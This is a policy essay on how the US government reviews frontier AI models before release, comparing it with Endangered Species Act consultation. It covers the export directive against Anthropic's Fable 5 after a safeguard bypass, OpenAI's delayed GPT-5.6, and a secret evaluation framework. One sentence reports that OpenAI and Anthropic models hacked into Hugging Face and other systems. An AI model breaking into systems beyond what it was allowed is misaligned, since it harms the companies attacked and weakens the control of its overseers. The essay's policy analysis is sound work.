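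The directive's legal basis was arguable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that risk reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But customers use Fable 5 over the internet while the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls, and the Commerce Department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the directive.

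#### The government's reasons and the company's objections

The government argued that the weakness was serious and that Anthropic would not deal with it. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. By the government's account, the letter was a last resort. Mayer Brown criticized the legal reasoning but accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual support to the fear that foreign intelligence services would exploit them.

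Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set by statute and based on technical facts.

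Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws and every model tested could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. These are strong claims and fairly easy for officials to check, but they come from the company with the most to gain from them. They also do not show whether someone could have pushed the method further.

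Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export directive, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But within two weeks officials had also restricted OpenAI's next model, which suggests they were worried about more than one company. OpenAI had agreed to the restriction, so Sacks's account could explain why only Anthropic got an order. Hostility toward Anthropic may still have made the government quicker to issue the order.

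#### How Anthropic got its models back

Talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department produced a partial settlement on 26 June. In a second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that there had been "significant progress" and exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove puts these partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use the model. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, noted that the letter changed nothing for Fable 5.

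Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

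The company made promises in return. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three from Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign engineers to help with the testing, and provide computing power for it.

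The episode reflects badly on the earlier review, whichever side is right about the weakness. If the weakness was as dangerous as Sacks said, thousands of hours of testing had missed it. If it was trivial, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product because the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a weakness was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

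### GPT-5.6 and later releases

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next major model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Officials had already seen what the model could do, and Lutnick wanted to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

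OpenAI reluctantly agreed to the request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The company opened a preview to the approved partners on 26 June and made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July.

The OpenAI case is better evidence than the Anthropic case that a review can change a release in advance. OpenAI's complaints make it fairly clear that the company would otherwise have released GPT-5.6 more widely from the start. But the known change is a delay of about two weeks for most customers, and it is less clear that the testing caused it. The source who spoke to Axios said that officials stepped in because the model had abilities like those of Mythos, and that they wanted to be sure companies with such powerful models had adequate safeguards. Officials may have wanted time to finish their tests, or time for defenders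 to use the model first. Both would be sensible reasons to wait, but only the tests could have led to changes in the model itself.

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. This suggests that the government reviewed the model, but not that the review had any effect. These summer cases don't show how officials reviewed later models such as GPT-6 and its successors, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, or whether they delayed or changed any of them. Outsiders depend heavily on what companies and officials choose to reveal.

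### A framework the public can't read

The framework required by section 3(b) was due on 1 August. On 3 August the White House said it was finished, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also kept the framework itself private, although it is not classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

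It is unclear how finished the framework was. The next day, officials met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies to go over what *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) calls the current draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The secrecy was harder to defend because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then confirmed that its own models had done similar things three times.

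On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories of the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Americans for Prosperity, which usually campaigns against regulation. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. They worried mainly about accountability, because the government would get early access to powerful models and might be able to restrict everyone else's access. They also argued that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needed to see the framework while working on its own.

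The coalition has the stronger argument. There are good reasons to classify the exact tests and detailed benchmarks, because a developer that knew the tests could train its model to do well on them, and a detailed benchmark could give attackers ideas. It is much harder to see how attackers would benefit from learning how long a review lasts, who signs off on it or what happens after a bad result. Publication would also show whether officials had added a requirement, missing from the executive order, that participating developers respond to the findings. If they have, the review is considerably stronger than the order suggests.

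### British testers and the industry accord

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

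The British institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its launch, so the request could have removed a second set of expert testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), and developers could again give the institute early access without upsetting Washington.

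On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on what it calls "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The six signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

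The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

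Under the accord, an auditor could look at how a company behaves between launches, which testing before release can't do. But the auditors have no date by which they must finish, and the commitments remain nonbinding, according to Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release its next model long before the auditor reported anything, and the deadlines alone would not give anyone the power to stop it.

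### How voluntary is it?

Much of the cooperation is real. OpenAI and Anthropic were letting the government test their models in 2024, long before any export directive, and OpenAI was working with officials on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline. The companies also have their own reasons to take part. Government testers can do classified work that a private company can't easily do, and people at the leading developers told Axios in May that they wanted to get defensive tools to defenders more quickly.

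The government has also given way several times, which shows that it does not have complete control over the developers. It dropped the idea of mandatory review, shortened the review period and reversed its request about British testers. In June it could only urge Meta to join.

Still, five weeks before the directive, the same people told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Anthropic then refused a request and lost its two best models for more than two weeks. OpenAI accepted a request it disliked and released its model soon afterwards. Other developers will have noticed. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors would worry about a company whose main product the government might turn off at any time.

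"Voluntary" no longer describes Anthropic's cooperation well. Its promise to cooperate on future models was one of the conditions for getting Fable 5 back, and Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if it doesn't. This is close to a licence with conditions, although section 3(c) says that the order creates no such thing. No other developer is publicly known to have made a comparable bargain, but Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes with many participants to become hard for companies to refuse.

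So a developer can probably decline a review if officials aren't worried about its models, but a developer with one of the strongest models for cyberattacks risks an order like the one Anthropic received. This gives the government considerable power over the releases that matter most, and in June it used that power quickly.

But neither the order nor any published rule ties the use of this power to what the testers find. Senior officials decide when to apply pressure, and they could ignore an alarming evaluation or act on a weak one depending on whether the company is in favour. A developer might also persuade a court that remote access is not an export.

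The method worked because Anthropic could cut off every user within hours, which no developer can do once it has published a model's weights.

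## Which releases must be reviewed, who decides, and who reviews?

A private company in the United States normally needs no federal permission to release an AI model. This makes section 7 hard to copy, because it applies to private projects only through a federal decision, such as the Army Corps's permit for the dam.

Pesticides are a closer parallel to AI models than dams are. Private companies make and sell them, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to license each one first. Earthjustice (2008), an environmental law group, points out that the consultation rules count "the granting of licenses" as a federal action. The EPA therefore has to consult the Services about these privately made products. No federal agency licenses AI models in this way.

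### When the agency has no choice

Even a federal licence doesn't trigger section 7 if the agency has no choice about granting it. The Supreme Court set this limit in *National Association of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007). Arizona had asked the EPA to let state officials issue permits for discharges into the state's waters. Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA "shall approve" such a request if the state meets nine criteria, all about its legal authority to run the programme.

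The EPA consulted the Fish and Wildlife Service. Section 7 doesn't apply to state permits, so the Service's regional office worried that Arizona could allow building that destroyed the habitat of a pygmy-owl and a rare cactus without considering either species. The EPA replied that the Clean Water Act left it no power to refuse the transfer for that reason. The two agencies' national offices took over the dispute, the Service found no jeopardy, and the EPA approved the transfer.

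If the EPA was right about the law, this consultation was a formality, because nothing the Service learned about the owl could have changed the decision. An appeals court ruled that the EPA was wrong and had to protect the species anyway. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four, holding that the duty to avoid jeopardy covers only actions over which an agency has discretion. Otherwise, it reasoned, section 7 would add a tenth criterion to a list that Congress had limited to nine.

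Congress could make the same mistake with AI by writing that the Commerce Department "shall" license any model whose developer has filed a safety plan and hired an auditor. The department would then have to license a model even if government testers found that it could shut down power stations. For the review to matter, the law has to let the department refuse a license because of the testers' findings.

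### Four possible links to a private release

A licensing statute would link model releases to government review most directly. It could cover models a company sells over the internet, models whose weights it publishes, and models it uses only internally. It would miss any model below the threshold Congress chose, and it would do little about weights a foreign developer published abroad. Officials can't create such a scheme under Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any mandatory licensing.

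Developers would probably object that requiring a licence violates their freedom of speech. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing something until the government approves. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court panel held that the export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, partly because it gave officials so much discretion. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, but it shows how a challenge to AI licensing might go.

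Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because programmers learn from reading each other's code and hardly anyone learns anything from reading weights. A developer would have a better argument about research papers, and perhaps about a model's answers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censorship boards to decide quickly and give applicants a prompt route to court. A licence that had these safeguards and covered only a few dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend.

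A licensing law therefore has to give officials some discretion, because without it the review can't affect the outcome, as in Arizona. But if they have too much, a court may strike down the licence as censorship. The safest course is probably a short public list of grounds for refusal that includes specific findings by the testers.

Export control is the link the government used against Anthropic in June. It can cover almost any public release, because almost any large service has foreign users. According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, specifically its power over activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. "Is informed" letters have often preceded public rules, but without broader AI regulation the Commerce Department may be able to act only through one private order after another, which would leave other developers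 guessing what they had to fix.

Export law also focuses too narrowly on foreign access. A developer that could verify its customers' nationality might be allowed to release a dangerous model to Americans only, even though American criminals could also use it to attack a hospital. Export rules generally exempt software that is freely available to the public, so they are poorly suited to published weights, the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. It would also remain unclear whether remote access is an export.

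Government purchasing looks more like section 7, because an agency that buys and uses a model is itself taking an action. Agencies could refuse to buy models that developers hadn't submitted for testing before release. This would protect the government's own systems and put some pressure on developers that want federal customers, but a company can choose to lose those sales. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Anthropic still released Fable 5 to the public in June.

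Purchasing rules can be challenged in court if they stray too far from purchasing. Several appeals courts blocked a requirement that federal contractors' employees get vaccinated against Covid-19, because the purchasing statute probably didn't authorize it. Testing a product that the government is about to buy is much easier to justify, but a demand to test everything the seller offers to other customers would be open to the same challenge.

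The last link is federal support, such as research grants, loans, time on government supercomputers or public land for data centres. An agency could make review a condition of this support if Congress has authorised it to set conditions. But this would miss every developer that relies on private money, and the richest developers can most easily do without federal support. Free-speech law also limits the conditions an agency can set. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside it. A condition would probably survive this test if it covered only models trained with federal computing time, but might not if it covered all of a company's models.

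Only a licensing statute could cover every dangerous release. While Congress decides whether to pass one, the other links could still be useful, especially purchasing, where the government has the clearest right to insist on tests.

### A low public threshold and a secret one

Once there is a link, someone must decide which cases are serious enough to review. The "may affect" threshold for consultation is low and public, and agencies must apply it "at the earliest possible time", according to the rule quoted in Mapes (2008), *Nat'l Ass'n of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife*. It brings in many cases. In 2006 the Fish and Wildlife Service received 26,762 requests for informal consultation and 1,936 for formal consultation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Consultation Regulations of the Endangered Species Act (ESA)*.

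The weak point is the "no effect" finding, which the action agency makes alone. Nobody knows how many of these findings are wrong, because most of the projects never reach the Services. NMFS did see 4,742 "no effect" findings on individual species, probably often because the same project needed consultation for another species. According to a table published by Evans and colleagues, NMFS disagreed with more than a fifth of these findings and found jeopardy in 55 of them. These projects had already come to NMFS's attention, so they may have been riskier than the ones it never saw. Even so, the error rate is too high to trust "no effect" findings without checking some of them.

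The trigger in Executive Order 14409 is worse, because the threshold is secret and a developer can avoid finding out whether its model meets it by not asking. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed its framework with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Open-source developers are the most likely to publish weights, which can't be recalled, so the companies planning irreversible releases may know the least about when to ask for a review.

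Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this arrangement with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria. The comparison is fair, though the exact tests must still be kept secret.

The government could avoid most of this problem with two thresholds. Crossing the first, which would be low and public, would require the developer to notify the reviewer, for example whenever a new model beat the company's previous best on a published hacking test. The reviewer would then use the classified benchmarks to decide how closely to examine the model. Consultation already works roughly like this, with "may affect" as the first threshold and "likely to adversely affect" as the second. The reviewer would have to handle more notices, some of them a waste of time, but a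 developer could no longer avoid review by failing to ask a question.

### When agencies reviewed themselves

The federal government has tried several times, usually to speed up consultation, to let action agencies do more of the Services' work themselves, an approach called self-consultation. The consultation rules allow an agency and the Services to agree on a different procedure if it protects species just as well overall, and the George W. Bush administration used this provision for forests and pesticides.

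The forest rule, issued in December 2003, covered work meant to prevent severe wildfires, such as thinning trees and controlled burning. Forest Service staff who had completed a course and passed an exam could decide, without the Services' written agreement, that a project was unlikely to harm a species.

The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Use of the ESA Section 7 Counterpart Regulations* (2011) examined 17 projects that the Forest Service had cleared in this way between March 2005 and February 2008. None of the 17 assessments adequately described the project's effects or the area they would reach, and eight lacked a checklist that the agreement required. The reviewers found these problems even though they had tried to reconstruct the strongest version of each argument when its reasoning was unclear.

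The review covered only the documents, so it doesn't show what happened to the fish. Many of the conclusions may have been right, since Evans and colleagues found that the Forest Service agreed with NMFS more often than most agencies did. But a reader of those 17 assessments could not have told which conclusions were well supported and which were right by luck.

The shortcut also saved less work than its supporters might have hoped. The Forest Service had certified 716 people by February 2005, but in about four years it used the procedure for only 24 projects involving NMFS's species. After briefly reviewing its own later assessments, the Forest Service recommended ending the agreement, and NMFS agreed in 2011.

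The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the rule soon afterwards, in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Salazar* (2012), after reconsidering its own 2006 decision to uphold it. The government had argued that consultation was delaying urgent work in forests at risk of fire, according to the abstract in UNEP (2012). The judge found no evidence that consultation had delayed any project under the fire plan, as Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Federal Judge Invalidates National Fire Plan Regulations* reports.

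#### The pesticide rule

The EPA had a better excuse for wanting a shortcut, because it had to review tens of thousands of pesticide registrations. Nobody in the later lawsuit disputed that the task was huge. The 2004 rule let the EPA decide by itself that a pesticide was unlikely to harm protected species. The rule was meant to shorten a process that took years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA's Pesticide Streamlining Rejected*.

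The Services' scientists thought the EPA's methods would miss dangers. The EPA's computer model of water pollution assumed a standard pool, although many animals live in puddles and muddy shallows where a pesticide can be more concentrated. The agency tested two kinds of bird to represent about 650. It usually looked at one active ingredient at a time, while salmon swim in rivers that contain many. In NMFS's comparison of literature searches on the insecticide diazinon and salmon, the EPA's preferred database produced two references and a broader search produced 17.

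Many of these problems arose because the EPA and the Services were answering different questions. The EPA's system was designed to decide whether a chemical was acceptable to sell, while the Services had to decide whether a species could survive that chemical on top of everything else in its environment. Even a careful, honest EPA assessment could therefore be a bad answer to the Services' question.

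In *Washington Toxics Coalition v. Dep't of Interior* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington set aside this part of the rule. It held that Congress had let the Services design different kinds of consultation but not eliminate consultation. The court upheld another part, which let the EPA draft an entire biological opinion that the Services could adopt, change or replace with their own. The environmental groups objected that this made it easier for the Services to agree with the EPA than to disagree, because they had to explain any changes in detail. The court replied that the law allowed this as long as the Services remained free to reject the draft.

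#### The 2008 rule

A third attempt, in December 2008, covered every federal agency. It gave agencies more discretion over when to consult and let them consider only effects that would not have happened without the project. It also gave the Services 60 days, or 120 with an extension, to answer an agency that thought its project was unlikely to harm a species. If the Services missed the deadline, the agency could go ahead without their agreement.

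The rule took effect on 15 January 2009 and lasted less than four months. Opponents sued, but the rule ended when the Services withdrew it on 4 May under a new president. Congress had let the administration skip the usual public comment period, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule was in force too briefly to show how agencies would have used it. The idea came back in a House draft of the 2018 Farm Bill, which proposed exempting pesticide and forest decisions from consultation with the Services.

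#### What this means for developers

AI developers now have the choice that the Forest Service and the EPA wanted, because they decide whether to ask for a review. They know their models better than anyone, and their tests may be excellent, but a developer could still make the EPA's mistake in good faith. It might test whether ordinary customers can get past the model's safeguards, when the government needs to know what a foreign intelligence service could do with stolen weights.

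The surviving part of the pesticide rule offers a better compromise. Developers could run most of the tests and draft the evaluation, saving the government a lot of work, but a model would count as harmless only after the reviewer agreed in writing. The environmental groups' complaint applies here too. An overworked reviewer will be tempted to sign whatever it receives, so the reviewer needs enough staff to repeat some of the tests.

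### Who does the reviewer answer to?

The Services are separate from most of the agencies they review, but they are not insulated from politics. The Fish and Wildlife Service belongs to the Interior Department, which also contains the Bureau of Land Management, whose projects the Service reviews. NMFS belongs to the Commerce Department and sometimes reviews decisions by its own fisheries managers.

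The pesticide case contains good evidence of interference by senior officials. The Services' technical team repeatedly and unanimously objected to the EPA's methods. Senior officials at the Services then signed a letter saying that those methods protected species as well as the Services' own review would. The court found nothing scientific in the record to support that claim. It also noted "disturbing indications" that the EPA had organized the agencies' cooperation to hide or play down their differences. Overriding the scientists was more serious in this case than on a single project, because the letter would have covered a long series of pesticides.

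The public learned about the dispute because the Services' emails and meeting notes became part of the court record. If officials override AI testers in a classified review, outsiders may have no such record to read.

#### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

In October an administration official told The Information, a news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

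In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

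Both sides have a point. An evaluation is useless if nobody with power reads it, and White House officials have shown that they can get a developer to delay a release. But the same officials negotiate with the companies and want American AI to succeed, so they may strongly prefer a particular answer, and testers who report to them will know it. The critics were warning of this danger and did not point to any finding that had been altered. However, the centre has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have difficulty noticing if a finding were altered. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August.

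The centre also lacks money and stable leadership. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. These weaknesses would make it hard for the centre to resist a determined company, and harder still to resist the White House.

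#### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

Combining these jobs isn't always a problem. The Services decide which species to protect and also judge whether a project would jeopardize them, but they publish both the list and the rules they apply. The NSA does both jobs in secret. It also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might want to use a model that finds software flaws. That is a reason to have somebody else check its judgement.

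The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. The Defense Department would choose qualified centres, and federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and staff who know how to test software.

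This would make technical errors less likely and give the government expertise that CAISI can't currently afford. It would do less to protect reviews from political pressure. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that chose the assessors would also run the agency they were checking. The assessors would be more independent if another body chose them or if they could send their findings directly to Congress.

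The Federation admits that an extra assessor would require time and resources. It calls this manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department under contract, but it gives no figure. Time may be the bigger difficulty, because the assessors would need some of the order's 30 days.

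## How early must a review happen to matter?

A review has to happen while the builder can still change the project. After that, the reviewer can only stop the project or let it go ahead, and both choices may be bad. The best-known example is Tellico Dam in Tennessee.

### A dam stopped at the last moment

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, started building the dam in 1967. It wanted to turn about 30 miles of the Little Tennessee River into a reservoir that would bring jobs and recreation to a poor area. In August 1973 a university biologist found a new species in the river, a three-inch fish called the snail darter. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act that December, when TVA had built about half the project.

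TVA had not yet spent most of the money when the biologist found the fish. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), another court had halted the work in 1972 because TVA had not properly studied the dam's environmental effects. TVA had spent $29 million by then. The discovery came during that halt, which lasted 21 months. TVA then resumed building, and by the spring of 1976 it had spent $78 million.

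The Interior Department listed the snail darter as endangered in late 1975 and warned that the reservoir would destroy its only known habitat. TVA proposed only to move the fish to another river, where scientists thought it could take 5 to 15 years to learn whether the species would survive. Local residents and conservationists sued. By the trial, TVA had finished about 80% of the project, and the judge estimated that stopping it would waste $53 million, a figure the plaintiffs disputed. The judge found that the dam would probably wipe out the fish but refused to stop construction, because the only alternative left was to scrap the whole project.

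The Supreme Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. By then Congress had spent more than $100 million, and TVA had only to close the gates. The majority reasoned that closing the gates was itself a federal agency action, and that section 7 made no exception for projects already under way. A 1966 law had required agencies to protect species only as far as was "practicable", but Congress dropped that qualification in 1973, so judges had no authority to weigh the money against the fish. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought section 7 covered only actions an agency was still deciding whether to take, and called the result absurd.

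So a late review can constrain an agency if the law lets someone stop the project no matter how much it has cost. But this is a poor way to design a review. The public had paid for a dam it couldn't use, and the waste gave TVA's supporters a strong argument for changing the law. Congress later exempted Tellico. The fish was discovered in 1973, early enough to save much of the money, but no law made TVA wait while anyone worked out what the fish needed.

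### What a builder can't do during consultation

In 1978, Congress added section 7(d) to the Endangered Species Act. Once consultation has started, it bars the agency and the applicant from making any "irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources" that would rule out a reasonable and prudent alternative. Spending money does not by itself break the rule. For example, a water district planning a dam that would affect steelhead could pay for surveys or buy trucks that it could resell, but it couldn't pour foundations that suited only the original design.

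The U.S. Code gives the rule some force by making any agency or applicant that breaks it ineligible for an exemption from the Act. It also requires the agency to finish its biological assessment of a major construction project before anyone signs a building contract.

The rule has gaps at the start of a project. It applies only after consultation begins, so a builder may gain by delaying the request. It also doesn't protect a species that the Services have proposed for listing but not yet listed. An agency must "confer" with the Services about such a species, but it can keep building. So even if section 7(d) had existed between 1973 and 1975, TVA could lawfully have done much of what it did in those years.

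### Reviewing a project in stages

Section 7(d) is harder to apply when a project involves a series of decisions. Oil development on federal land begins with a lease, and exploration, drilling and production may follow years later. When the government sells the lease, nobody knows whether any wells will be drilled, or where. Two federal appeals courts disagreed about how much of the later activity the first review had to cover.

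*North Slope Borough v. Andrus* (1980) concerned oil leases in the Beaufort Sea, off Alaska, where endangered bowhead whales migrate. NMFS had said it didn't know enough to judge whether oil development would jeopardize the whales. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless let the leasing go ahead. The court accepted that the government had to consider the whole project, but the offshore leasing statute divided development into stages and let the Interior Secretary block the later ones. The leases therefore didn't commit the government to any drilling that would harm whales.

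*Conner v. Burford* (1988) concerned more than 700 oil and gas leases in two Montana national forests where grizzly bears live. The Fish and Wildlife Service had reviewed only the leasing, because it knew too little about the drilling that might follow. The leases contained conditions to protect the bears, and the government promised further consultation at each later step. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not enough. The Service knew where the bears lived and how they used the land, so it could have identified likely conflicts before the government sold the leases. The court said the Alaskan case was different because the law on onshore leases had no similar system of staged approvals.

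The consultation rules now include a compromise for projects that a statute lets an agency carry out in steps. The Services can issue an opinion on one step if they also give their views on the whole project. The agency must keep gathering data and consulting, and there must be a reasonable likelihood that the finished project will avoid jeopardy. This compromise seems right to me in principle, but it works only if somebody can still say no at a later step.

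### The clock

The statute allows 90 days for formal consultation, and the rules allow the Services another 45 to deliver the biological opinion, for a total of 135. The 135 days start only when the agency has supplied all the information the rules require. A biological assessment has its own limit of 180 days, so using both periods in full would take 315 days, plus any informal discussions.

An agency and the Services can agree to extend consultation. If a private applicant is involved, they must first explain in writing why they need more time, what information is missing and when they expect to finish. They also need the applicant's consent to extend it to 150 days or more.

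A missed deadline doesn't approve the project. The Corps would still have a duty to avoid jeopardy, and it would take a serious legal risk if it issued the dam permit without an opinion. No similar duty or legal risk applies when the window of up to 30 days in Executive Order 14409 closes. The developer can then give the model to its partners even if the testers have barely started.

### Reopening a review, and acting before one

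A finished consultation doesn't settle the matter forever. The rules require reinitiation on any of four grounds:

- The project kills or harms more animals than the incidental take statement allows.
- New information reveals effects that the review didn't consider.
- The agency changes the project in a way that causes such effects.
- The Services list a new species, or designate new critical habitat, that the project may affect.

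The agency must also still have some control over the project. If the Corps had kept no power over how the water district ran its dam, the consultation could not be reopened.

Formal consultation usually comes before an agency acts. In an emergency, such as a disaster or a national security emergency, the rules let the agency consult informally, act at once, and start formal consultation as soon as practicable after the emergency is under control. This makes sense for a wildfire, because an agency shouldn't have to wait 135 days for permission to put it out.

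On 20 January 2025 President Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 and told agencies to use this procedure for energy projects as far as the law allowed. The Interior Department adopted it that April. But a mine or pipeline takes years to build and may operate for decades, so by the time formal consultation starts, the builder may have made the commitments that section 7(d) is meant to prevent. The order's definition of energy also left out wind and solar power, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of electricity. Fifteen states sued over the declaration in May 2025.

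Officials would face the same temptation with AI review, because they could describe competition with China as a permanent emergency. An exception for AI should therefore name a specific model and incident, and it should expire.

### Six stages of an AI model

An AI model also passes through stages, and each one leaves fewer ways to change course.

| Stage | What a reviewer could learn | What the developer could still change | What nobody could undo |
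|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a training run | The size of the run, the data, the security plans, and a forecast based on smaller models | Almost everything, including whether to train the model | Some spending on chips and power |
| Finished training | What the model can do without safeguards | Further training, safeguards, and who gets access | The cost of training, and any theft of the weights |
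| Internal use | How the model behaves on long, real tasks, and whether the company's monitoring works | The model's permissions, the monitoring, and the decision to release | Work the model has already done, or damage outside the company |
| Trusted partners | How useful the model is against real systems, and how well partners protect it | The safeguards, and the date and terms of public release | Anything partners have leaked |
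| General release | How ordinary users and criminals try to misuse it | Safeguards and access, including complete withdrawal | Attacks that users have already carried out |
| Published weights | How other people modify it | Only the developer's future models | The spread of copies |

Reviewers can't test a large model directly until a version of it exists, so they have to rely on forecasts when they review the training plan. *Conner* suggests that this doesn't justify skipping the review. Reviewers could still ask what the developer expects the model to do, and whether the developer's security is good enough for a model with those abilities. *North Slope* supports letting training start despite the uncertainty, but only if someone can block a later stage, a power nobody has under Executive Order 14409.

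Training a model doesn't by itself rule out safer ways to release it, so a version of section 7(d) for AI could let training continue during a review, but it would have to prohibit publishing the weights. It should probably also stop the developer from signing contracts that promise customers a launch date, because those contracts make a delay more expensive, which puts pressure on the reviewer.

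The order's 30 days may come too late to cover internal use. Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, point out that companies often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them, and never release some of them. They want the government to test those models too.

### How long testers have had

Testers outside the companies have often had very little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some of them just days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

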